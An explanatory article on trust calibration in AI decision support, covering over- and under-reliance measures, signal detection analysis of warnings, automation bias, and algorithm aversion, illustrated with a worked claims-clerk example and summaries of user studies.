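# Alerting users to an AI's mistakes without putting them off it: trust calibration in decision support

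## What is well-placed trust in an imperfect AI adviser, and how is it measured?

Decision support is software that recommends an answer or an action to a person, who then makes the final decision. A dermatologist may see an AI's classification of a skin lesion before deciding on a biopsy, and a buyer may see an automated estimate of whether a used car is overpriced. Such systems are often right but sometimes wrong, and their users sometimes accept bad recommendations and reject good ones. Trust calibration means matching a user's trust to the system's reliability, both overall and from case to case. Psychologists and engineers studied this problem in cockpits and paper mills long before today's AI, and much of the vocabulary dates from then.

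Suppose an insurer gives a claims clerk an AI adviser. For each claim the clerk must decide whether to pay or investigate, and the AI recommends one or the other. It is right on 80 claims in 100. The insurer would like the clerk to catch the other 20 and could try several methods. With a general warning, she learns that the AI can be wrong, but not where. An alert marks one recommendation as possibly wrong, and is a false alarm if that recommendation is right. A cognitive forcing step makes her think before she can accept the advice, for instance by having her enter her own answer first. Under abstention, the AI withholds its advice on some claims. Any of these might help her tell bad recommendations from good ones, or might just put her off the system, so that she discards good advice along with the bad. She accepts less advice in both cases, so the insurer can't distinguish them by looking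 only at how much she accepts.

### Trust, reliance and delegation

Trust is the user's belief about how well the AI will perform, and reliance is accepting its advice or letting it act. The standard account of the difference is Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that drew on research about pilots, plant operators and ordinary working relationships. It places trust in a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Strictly, on this account, trust is an attitude based on beliefs about the machine, and reliance is the behaviour that can follow.

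People's trust in a system does not fully determine whether they rely on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) mentions the opposite case, a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway after concluding that it is still the best option. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' scores on a trust questionnaire had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed an AI's recommendations. Squared, that is about 0.18, so differences in the questionnaire score accounted for roughly 18% of the variation in following the advice.

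Accepting a recommendation after reading it is one kind of reliance. Another is delegation, in which the user lets the AI decide or act before seeing its output. Monitoring means checking the AI's outputs or actions, with the power to correct them. If the insurer lets the AI pay small claims on its own, it has delegated them, and the clerk may then check every payment, a sample or none. How much to delegate and how closely to monitor are separate choices that depend on different information. A user deciding whether to delegate has only her general opinion of the system, whereas when monitoring she can also examine the case in front of her. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring as a search for cues that something has gone wrong. One precondition is that the overseer can perceive those cues. A badly designed interface, too little time or missing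 training can prevent that, and even a sceptical overseer cannot notice a cue that the screen doesn't show.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Advice can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it, which makes four outcomes. The two good outcomes are accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

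In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, writing about automation in general, called the corresponding behaviors misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation, and they held that false alarms often cause it. They used a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so the user isn't necessarily at fault. Lee and See give industrial examples of misuse and disuse. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.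 Two terms from psychology are often used to explain such behavior. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. Algorithm aversion is the avoidance of an algorithm even when it does better than the alternative, often after seeing it err.

Lee and See tied misuse and disuse of automation to calibration, the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes different levels of capability. Suppose the 100 claims consist of 60 motor claims, of which the AI gets 57 right, and 40 household claims, of which it gets 23 right. A clerk who expects it to be right four times in five on every claim is perfectly calibrated on average but has no resolution, because she trusts it too little on motor claims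 and far too much on household claims. Calibrated trust in the full sense needs resolution as well as a correct average. Lee and See also describe a related property, specificity, which concerns whether trust attaches to particular functions of a system and follows changes in its performance over time.

A general warning can improve a user's calibration without helping her catch the AI's errors. Suppose the clerk believes the AI is right 95% of the time, and a warning lowers her estimate to the true figure of 80%. If she has nothing else to go on, her best choice on any single claim is still to accept the advice, so she will still accept all 20 errors in 100 claims.

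A user benefits from judging an AI's advice case by case only if she can identify some of its errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can identify, from random errors, which follow no identifiable pattern. If all of an AI's errors were random, the user's best policy would be to always accept its advice if it does better than she does on average, and never accept it if it does worse.

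### Discrimination and the criterion

The simplest measures are two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Neither the over-reliance rate nor the under-reliance rate means much alone. For example, a clerk who rejects all of the AI's advice has an over-reliance rate of zero. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, uses both rates to measure separately how well a person distinguishes good advice from bad and how readily she accepts advice in general.

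The model works like this when applied to advice. Each recommendation makes some impression of soundness on the clerk. Right recommendations make a better impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and she accepts whatever exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the share of right advice that she accepts and F for the share of wrong advice that she accepts, the usual formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them in a study of when language models act, are:

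d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the clerk accepts wrong advice as readily as right advice. She leans towards accepting advice if c is negative and towards rejecting it if c is positive.

Signal detection researchers call F the "false-alarm rate", but the term does not refer to mistaken alerts. Some papers, including *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat the AI's error as the signal to detect, which reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ unchanged. The formulas don't work if a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual correction is to add half a case to the count and one to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to people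 guessing whether a teammate is an AI.

### Two warnings

The clerk's department could compare two candidate warnings, A and B, by counting what an average clerk does with 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | No warning | Warning A | Warning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 76 | 65 | 74 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| All advice accepted (of 100) | 94 | 79 | 82 |
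| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 71 | 86 |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 19% | 7.5% |
| Over-reliance rate | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| d′ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.69 |
| c | −1.46 | −0.71 | −0.59 |

The task is yes-or-no, so rejecting wrong advice always yields the right answer. Without a warning, the clerk gets 78 claims right, 76 by following correct advice and 2 by rejecting wrong advice. She follows correct advice at a rate (H) of 0.95 and wrong advice at a rate (F) of 0.90. The corresponding z values are 1.64 and 1.28, and d′ is the difference between them, 0.36. Under warning A, H falls to 0.81 and F to 0.70. Both z values fall by about 0.76, to 0.89 and 0.52, so d′ stays the same. The clerk has raised her threshold for following advice but is no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Under warning B, H falls only slightly, to 0.925, while F drops to 0.40, and d′ rises to 1.69.

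Warning A would look like a success in an evaluation that reported only over-reliance, which fell from 90% to 70%. But the clerk rejected 11 more good recommendations while catching only 4 more bad ones. She made 71 correct decisions, fewer than she made without a warning and fewer than the 80 she would have made by accepting every recommendation. Only warning B helped the clerk and the AI together make more correct decisions than the AI alone.

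A fails because it makes the clerk more cautious without improving her discrimination, which moves her away from the criterion that maximises correct decisions. That criterion depends on how often the advice is right as well as on d′, and for these 100 claims it is c = ln(20/80) ÷ d′. With d′ at 0.36 it is about −3.8, which means accepting practically everything. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, also conclude from their own model of advice-taking that leaning towards acceptance improves the joint result when the AI is more accurate than the person. Under B the best criterion would be about −0.8, and the clerk is already close to it.

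These comparisons treat all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are in practice. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the best criterion is the one that maximises the expected payoff. Warning A causes 11 extra rejections of good advice and prevents 4 acceptances of bad advice, so it is better than no warning if accepting bad advice does more than 2.75 times as much damage as rejecting good advice. That is plausible for an insurer, since a needless investigation may take an hour of work while a fraudulent claim costs thousands. Warning B is still better than A however much damage each kind of mistake does, because it produces fewer of both.

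The example also shows that d′ is unreliable when the AI makes few errors. If the unwarned clerk had accepted 19 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 18, F would equal H and her d′ would be zero. Wrong advice is scarce in these experiments, and 20 cases from one person are too few to estimate d′ reliably, so researchers need many people, many errors or both.

### What a fall in trust or acceptance leaves open

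Warning A lowered total acceptance by 15 recommendations and warning B by 12. Someone who knew only those two figures could not tell which warning had worked, and might well guess A. A warning can also work without changing total acceptance. A third warning might leave the clerk accepting 94 recommendations, as before, but with 79 of them right and 15 wrong, and she would then get 84 claims right.

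Trust scores measure well-placed trust even less directly, because they reflect behaviour only loosely, and chiefly the willingness to accept advice. Lee and See cite a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how the system is performing, though this needs testing. A single surprising result should not carry much weight, but it is enough to show that one cannot assume a less trusting user is more watchful.

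Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of well-placed trust. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices in 16 used-car listings were reasonable or too high. They received advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right for exactly 75% of them. Some participants saw only the overall recommendation. Others also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the technical data, and some of them were given written explanations too. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% with the simplest display to 66.9% with the fullest, an apparent benefit of transparency.

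The four outcomes, however, show that with the fullest display participants accepted more of the right advice (77.4%, up from 67.8% with the barest) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%, down from 43.8%). These rates give a d′ of about 0.31 for the barest display and 0.38 for the fullest, a slight change, while c moves from −0.31 to −0.56. People agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and this raised their accuracy because the AI was right three times in four. Mishra and colleagues interpret their data the same way. The shift is the reverse of the one warning A produced. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation unread.

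### Taking the user's own answer into account

Acceptance rates have another weakness. If the clerk would have paid a claim anyway and the AI recommends paying it, her acceptance shows nothing about whether she relied on the AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore borrow a procedure from research on human advice, in which the person answers, sees the advice, and answers again. They set aside the cases where the first answer and the advice coincide, and count what happens in the disagreements:

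relative AI reliance (RAIR) = moves from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ all cases of a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases of a right first answer and wrong advice

RAIR is high when people let the AI correct them, and RSR is high when they keep their own answers despite its mistakes. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both, along with a simpler measure called the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer, right or wrong. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance the user moves divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If someone first says 100, sees a recommendation of 200 and settles on 150, the weight of advice is one half. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible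 AI* (2025) points out that measures such as the switch fraction and the weight of advice describe how much people rely on AI, and that it is harder to judge whether they rely on it appropriately.

Suppose that before seeing any advice, the clerk is right on 48 of the 80 claims that the AI gets right and on 14 of the 20 that it gets wrong. She and the AI then disagree on 46 claims. If she also never changes an answer that the AI shares, the totals in the earlier table imply the following.

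| | No warning | Warning A | Warning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to right advice (of 32): RAIR | 28 (88%) | 17 (53%) | 26 (81%) |
| Kept own right answer (of 14): RSR | 2 (14%) | 6 (43%) | 12 (86%) |
| Switched at all (of 46) | 40 (87%) | 25 (54%) | 28 (61%) |

Warning A raised RSR but lowered RAIR by more, while Warning B raised RSR sixfold with little loss in RAIR. The switch fraction and total acceptance each fell by a similar amount under both warnings.

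The unwarned clerk's d′ of 0.36 in the earlier table came from her own knowledge of claims, because she starts out agreeing with 60% of the right advice and only 30% of the wrong. Without a warning, she could not tell good advice from bad when it contradicted her. In these disagreements, with RAIR as H and 1 − RSR as F, d′ is close to zero without a warning (0.08) and under warning A (−0.10), and almost 2 under warning B.

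Berger and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on subjects ranging from skin cancer and colonoscopy to deepfakes and hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own 80% of the time. Those pooled averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. Like the clerk, people were poor at telling good advice from bad, but they leaned the opposite way and mostly stuck to their first answer, although the AI was right on 77% of cases overall. Because they already leaned this way, a warning that made them even more reluctant would very likely cause more errors than it prevented.

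### Current practice and its disputes

Researchers have not settled on any of these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on what the field calls appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported some form of over-reliance, and only 8 reported under-reliance. Ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. Twenty also collected questionnaire data on trust, confidence and the like, but Raees and Papangelis say such data do not necessarily show whether users rely appropriately. The measures they tabulate do not include d′. Fewer experiments reported under-reliance than over-reliance, which is a problem for anyone evaluating warnings, because the damage a warning does shows up in under-reliance.

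Papers also use the same term for different quantities. The over-reliance rate defined above divides by all cases of wrong advice, which gives the unwarned clerk 18 out of 20, or 90%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only where a user had the right answer and gave it up. The clerk did this on 12 of the 14 occasions when she could have, or 86%, but the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the 12 by all disagreements, which gives 26%. All three percentages describe the same person's behaviour on the same claims, so over-reliance figures from different papers can't be compared without checking the denominators. Papers also differ on "appropriate reliance", which Mishra and colleagues use for the accuracy of final decisions and Schemmer and colleagues use for the pair of RAIR and RSR.

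One substantive disagreement among researchers is how to score cases in which the user and the AI make the same mistake. The oldest approach, which half or nearly half of the reviewed studies follow, scores any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave shared mistakes out, since nobody can observe whether the advice made a difference. A less common approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, counts them as harmful reliance. Leaving them out seems right for assigning blame, but an insurer that wants to know how many bad recommendations get past its clerks should count them, because a good alert might have caught those too.

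A second dispute is whether always accepting an AI's advice can be appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues cite work from 2008 by Wang and others, which holds that if automation is right 99% of the time and the person 50%, always relying on it is appropriate because that gives the best results. Raees and Papangelis object that such users merely comply. Both positions have merit, and the distinction between random and systematic errors helps decide between them. If nobody can detect the errors, compliance is the best available policy and a warning can only do harm. But when people could detect some of them, complying means getting decisions wrong that they could have got right.

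Twenty of the 22 studies asked for a first answer before showing the advice, because RAIR and RSR require one. Much deployed software, however, shows its recommendation immediately. Users who have just committed to an answer may treat contrary advice differently from users who never formed a view, so the two-step procedure may change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

The evidence is also narrower than the number of studies suggests. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited laypeople or online crowd workers, often for tasks outside their experience, and seven used simulated advice instead of a working model. Most measured people in a single sitting, although trust presumably changes over weeks of use. Almost all set tasks with one right answer, and users could only accept or reject the advice. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has no such fixed answer, and almost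 no measures exist for that case. For example, a clerk may correct one wrong figure in an AI-drafted letter and send the rest unchanged, which none of the four outcomes describes.

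## Why do people miss AI mistakes they could have caught?

A clerk who pays a fraudulent claim on the AI's advice may never have looked for a mistake, or may have decided that looking wasn't worth the time. She may have noticed something odd but dismissed it because the recommendation seemed plausible. Or she may not have known the rule that the claim broke. An over-reliance rate doesn't distinguish between these causes, but an alert can only help if it supplies what she lacked, whether that was attention, time, motivation or knowledge.

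### Advice in place of a search

Without an AI, a claims clerk has to check the invoices, the dates and the policy to decide whether a claim is sound. When the screen already shows a recommendation to pay, she only needs to decide whether there is a reason to reject it, which she can do at a glance. Substituting this quick check for her own review is the core of automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. She may pay a bad claim because the AI recommended paying it, or overlook a missing signature because the AI didn't flag it.

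Complacency is a closely related failure, in which people check a usually reliable machine less than its faults warrant. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) draws on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that treats complacency and automation bias as failures of attention. On this view, a user can have the evidence of an error in front of her and not take it in. Susan Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, a newspaper-style column, describes an experiment in which people who worked with a robot did about 20% worse at detection. One of the researchers, Cymek, told Pinker that radiologists also make less effort when they know somebody else has already checked a mammogram. That sounds like a loss of motivation as much as of attention, and observers can't easily tell the two apart.

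Even users who are actively working with an AI may not be paying attention to its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, users said they could keep prompting, approving actions and asking for fixes while caring only whether the final result worked. One said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and led them to start checking again.

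An alert could provide the same jolt before the mistake does harm. If inattention is the problem, what the alert points to should matter. "Compare the repair date with the accident date" gets the clerk searching again, while she can dismiss "this may be wrong" with the same glance she gave the recommendation.

### The price of a check

Some users skip checks deliberately. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. This can be sensible, because checking everything would use up the time the AI was meant to save.

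Dell'Acqua modeled this trade-off in a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A right decision is worth 1 to the user. Checking the advice always reveals the right answer but subtracts C from that value, leaving her with 1 − C. If she follows the advice unchecked, she can expect 1 − e, where e is the chance that the advice is wrong. She therefore checks whenever e is greater than C.

Suppose that the effort of checking a claim lowers the clerk's payoff by 0.15, and that she can't tell which recommendations are more likely to be wrong. If the AI is right on 80 claims in 100, its error rate e is 0.20, so she checks everything and gets all 100 right. If the insurer then buys a better AI that is right on 90, e falls to 0.10, so she checks nothing and gets 90 right. The joint result is worse even though the AI makes half as many errors. The clerk is responding sensibly to rare errors,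 and her expected payoff per claim rises from 0.85 to 0.90. The insurer loses only because it gains nothing from the effort she saves. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that real checks are imperfect but argues that the same tension remains.

He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's true score. One group of recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right on about 75%, about 85% or practically all of the applications, and their instructions stated its accuracy. They also practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted. The results below combine his averages for the group without AI with his estimates of how each AI changed them.

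| | No AI | AI right on 75% | AI right on 85% | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The paper's best-known result is that recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI did better than those with the 85%-accurate AI, but the evidence for it is weak. On right-or-wrong decisions, the difference is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference is borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05) only when the score also accounts for recruiters' stated confidence.

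The time recruiters spent on each application doesn't quite fit the title either. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, while those with the weaker AI spent ten seconds longer. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the stated accuracy. Recruiters were told that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, or that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some", so it is unclear whether the extra effort came from the lower accuracy or the less favourable description.

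Collins also observes that the recruiters with the 85% AI would have done better by following it every time, which would have given them a score of 85%. The recruiters with the 75% AI did as well as that AI would have done alone. The follow rates in the table imply that they overruled it about 47 times in 100, catching nearly all of its 25 mistakes but also rejecting about 23 good recommendations. Dell'Acqua doesn't report this split. Such a high catch rate would be remarkable for people who were right only 72% of the time unaided, so the estimate is uncertain.

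The recruiter experiment doesn't seem to have been repeated directly, but *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested its underlying idea. Online participants judged whether statements were true, with access to probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this made their own judgement only slightly less precise, and they still decided significantly better with the AI's full assessment than with no AI. A simpler signal with only three levels did about as well as the full assessment. Better AI can reduce human effort, but no one has shown that this reduction usually outweighs the benefit of better advice.

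An alert can make a particular case worth checking. In the example above, a check costs 0.15 and the better AI errs on 10% of claims. If an alert means that a claim has a 50% chance of being wrong, the clerk has good reason to check it, as long as she believes the alert. Paying people to stay vigilant raises the value of a right decision instead. Neither an alert nor payment helps a clerk who has no time to open the file. In one of the experiments covered in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit generally lowered accuracy, and participants still relied heavily on the AI. Users under that kind of pressure need time to act on an alert, which might mean stopping the clock or moving the case to another queue.

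### A wrong answer as a starting point

People also miss errors when the evidence is on the screen and takes seconds to read. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. The suggestion was too harsh for some teachers, who saw four correct parts and a fair mark of 8, and too lenient for the rest, who saw one correct part and a fair mark of 2. The researchers also randomly varied whether teachers were told the suggestion came from a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave her own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off in either case.

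When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics and location, it is 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which Goulas and colleagues report as 22%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI. That difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval, −0.63 to +0.41, doesn't on its own exclude an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, Goulas and colleagues report a combined analysis in which the effect of the AI label differs significantly between harsh and lenient suggestions.

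The AI label explains only a small part of what the teachers missed. Even when a harsh mark came from a colleague, nearly half of the 3-point error remained on average. Goulas and colleagues describe this as anchoring, in which the first number people see influences their later estimates. Anchoring can occur without any trust in machines. No group of teachers marked the work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show exactly how much the suggested mark of 5 influenced them, but the checklist makes it unlikely that they lacked the knowledge to do better.

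The reason the AI label mattered only for harsh marks is less clear. The researchers propose that teachers read strictness as a sign of competence. In their statistical analysis, ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the effect. But teachers gave these ratings after marking the work, and they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague even when the suggestion was harsh. A lower opinion of the AI does not easily explain why they deferred to it more, so the researchers' explanation remains a conjecture.

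The teachers were also sceptical of AI in general, averaging −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5 when asked whether they would be willing to let it grade. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, she adds that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to learn when their own judgement is likely to fail. This is her opinion, since the experiment didn't test a warning or any training.

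People are also drawn to wrong answers on tasks without marks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test of 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Even on these questions, people who saw the model's outputs directly adopted wrong answers more often than not.

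If an alert appears next to the AI's suggested mark of 5, the teacher still sees the 5. She may raise it only to 6, even though the checklist supports an 8. To overcome this anchoring, the alert would have to get her to work out the mark again from the checklist instead of adjusting the 5.

### Too much trust and too little in the same people

The caseworkers studied in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) did not simply believe or disbelieve a chatbot's suggestions. They work for nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles and help people apply for food stamps, a US benefit with intricate eligibility rules. Each of the 125 caseworkers answered 45 hard but realistic multiple-choice questions. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged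 from 53% to 100% across caseworkers.

Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% right. Those with the best chatbots, which were right 96% to 100% of the time, got 76% right, though they would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. Caseworkers' accuracy began to fall behind the chatbot's when the chatbot was right around 80% of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call the levelling-off that follows the "AI underreliance plateau". The shortfall is clear, but the plateau is less certain, because only 17 caseworkers had chatbots in the range from 80% to 93%, and the standard errors are large enough that accuracy may have kept rising steadily.

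Wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy, by about two-thirds on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer alone. That figure rests on just four questions, but accuracy also fell across the 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers. Accuracy on these was 38% without a chatbot, 73% with a right suggestion and about 20% with a wrong one.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how people behaved when they and the chatbot would have disagreed. If right suggestions never spoiled a right answer and wrong ones never repaired a wrong answer, then out of every 100 answers, right suggestions corrected 35 of the 62 that would have been wrong, a RAIR of about 56%. Wrong suggestions spoiled 18 of the 38 that would have been right, leaving 20, an RSR of about 53%. The corresponding d′ is only about 0.23. Caseworkers took up about half of the suggestions that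 contradicted what they would have answered, with little regard to whether the suggestions were right.

Someone this poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones will both over-rely and under-rely, wherever she sets her threshold. The caseworkers' own reports are consistent with this. They said they had followed about 70% of the suggestions, and this share didn't differ significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of its accuracy correlated at 0.04 with its real accuracy. If a caseworker follows 70% of right suggestions and 70% of wrong ones, then with a chatbot that is right on 60 questions in 100, she accepts 28 wrong suggestions and rejects 18 right ones. With one that is right on 96, she accepts about 3 wrong ones and rejects about 29 right ones. An observer would call her too trusting in the first case and too sceptical in the second, though she behaved the same way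 in both.

This indifference to quality also bears on the idea that rare errors make people careless, since rare errors can hardly change how much people check if people don't know that the errors are rare. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, and they followed the more accurate one more often. These caseworkers apparently had to guess, and Gosciak and colleagues recommend that developers tell users a chatbot's overall accuracy. The caseworkers also didn't obviously save effort, taking a median of about 37 seconds per question with a chatbot and 38 without. But they may have spent less time on the problem itself, because the time with a chatbot included reading its suggestion.

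Gosciak and colleagues attribute the unused good advice to a lack of trust in the chatbot, but overconfidence could also explain it. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that participants gave the AI's assessments too little weight almost entirely because they overrated their own judgement. Considered separately, their response to the AI's assessments was about as strong as it should have been. If the same is true of caseworkers, praising the chatbot would not address the cause.

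Experts have this problem too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. They are not independent, because the same shadow on a scan can mislead both the radiologist and the AI. A radiologist who forgets this will be too reassured when the AI shares her mistake, even if she gives it too little weight when it disagrees. The experienced recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study likewise gained only 11 percentage points from the near-perfect AI, compared with 17 for the less experienced, because they were more inclined to follow their own judgment.

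For people like these, a message that only raises or lowers trust reduces one error, accepting wrong suggestions or rejecting right ones, by increasing the other. An alert has to give them information about the particular answer, so that they have a reason to treat a wrong suggestion differently from a right one.

### Errors that the user cannot catch

On the hard questions, the caseworkers who worked alone got 22% right. The questions had four or five options, so guessing would have given 20% to 25%. The caseworkers had practically no knowledge to help them spot a wrong suggestion.

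An alert on such a question can do little good. The insurance clerk had a yes-or-no choice, but a caseworker who rejects a wrong suggestion still has three or four options left, and a guess among them will be right at most a third of the time. If the alert is false and she rejects a correct suggestion, her answer will be wrong. Correct suggestions had raised accuracy on these questions from 22% to 68%, so false alerts could undo a large gain.

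Professionally trained people may still lack the knowledge to catch an AI's mistake, or fail to use it. DHInsights, a health-technology news site, reports a study by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors judged a treatment to be effective for patients whom an AI had classified as sensitive or less sensitive to it. In one experiment, patients healed equally often with and without the treatment, but the doctors didn't notice. They needed only to compare the two healing rates, which takes no medical training. Laypeople had done about as badly in an earlier study by the same team. An alert with the text "compare with the untreated patients" might have helped both groups, but the study didn't test one.

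People can also lose knowledge by relying on the machine. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating routine work leaves people to watch for the unexpected, the hardest part of the job, while eroding the skills they need for it. A programmer quoted in *Looks Fine to Me* said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Such a user may need more help from an alert in a few years than they do today.

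If the user can't judge the answer, an alert has to include something to check it against, such as a second opinion or the text of the rule. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word beside each suggestion, for caseworkers who don't know the rule. They caution that reading it takes time and motivation, which are often scarce in real offices. Even in their experiment, about 37% of the caseworkers failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully.

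## When does seeing a mistake make people stop using an AI?

An alert that works shows users mistakes they would otherwise have missed. This could backfire if seeing those mistakes triggers algorithm aversion and users give up a system that is still worth using. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this reaction and provided the first systematic evidence for it.

### The forecasting experiments

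In their first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They read the applications of past students and forecast each student's later success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for ten official rounds. Each round paid $1 if the forecast came within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before choosing, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results. Others saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants, both sets of forecasts, or neither.

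Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Seeing their own results, which were worse, did not make people significantly less willing to bet on themselves. The same happened when people chose between the model and another participant, and when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across five studies, 741 people saw both the model and the human perform before choosing. Although 83% of them saw the model do better, this group was among the least likely to choose it.

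The choice cost them money. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 and the participants' own $1.38. Across the five studies, betting on the human reduced the bonus by between 22% and about 40%. On a five-point scale, confidence in the first study's model was about 3.1 among people who had not seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had. The two groups had about the same confidence in their own forecasts. Those who had seen the model perform were therefore about as confident in it as in their own forecasts, and people who rated the model and the human equally mostly chose the human.

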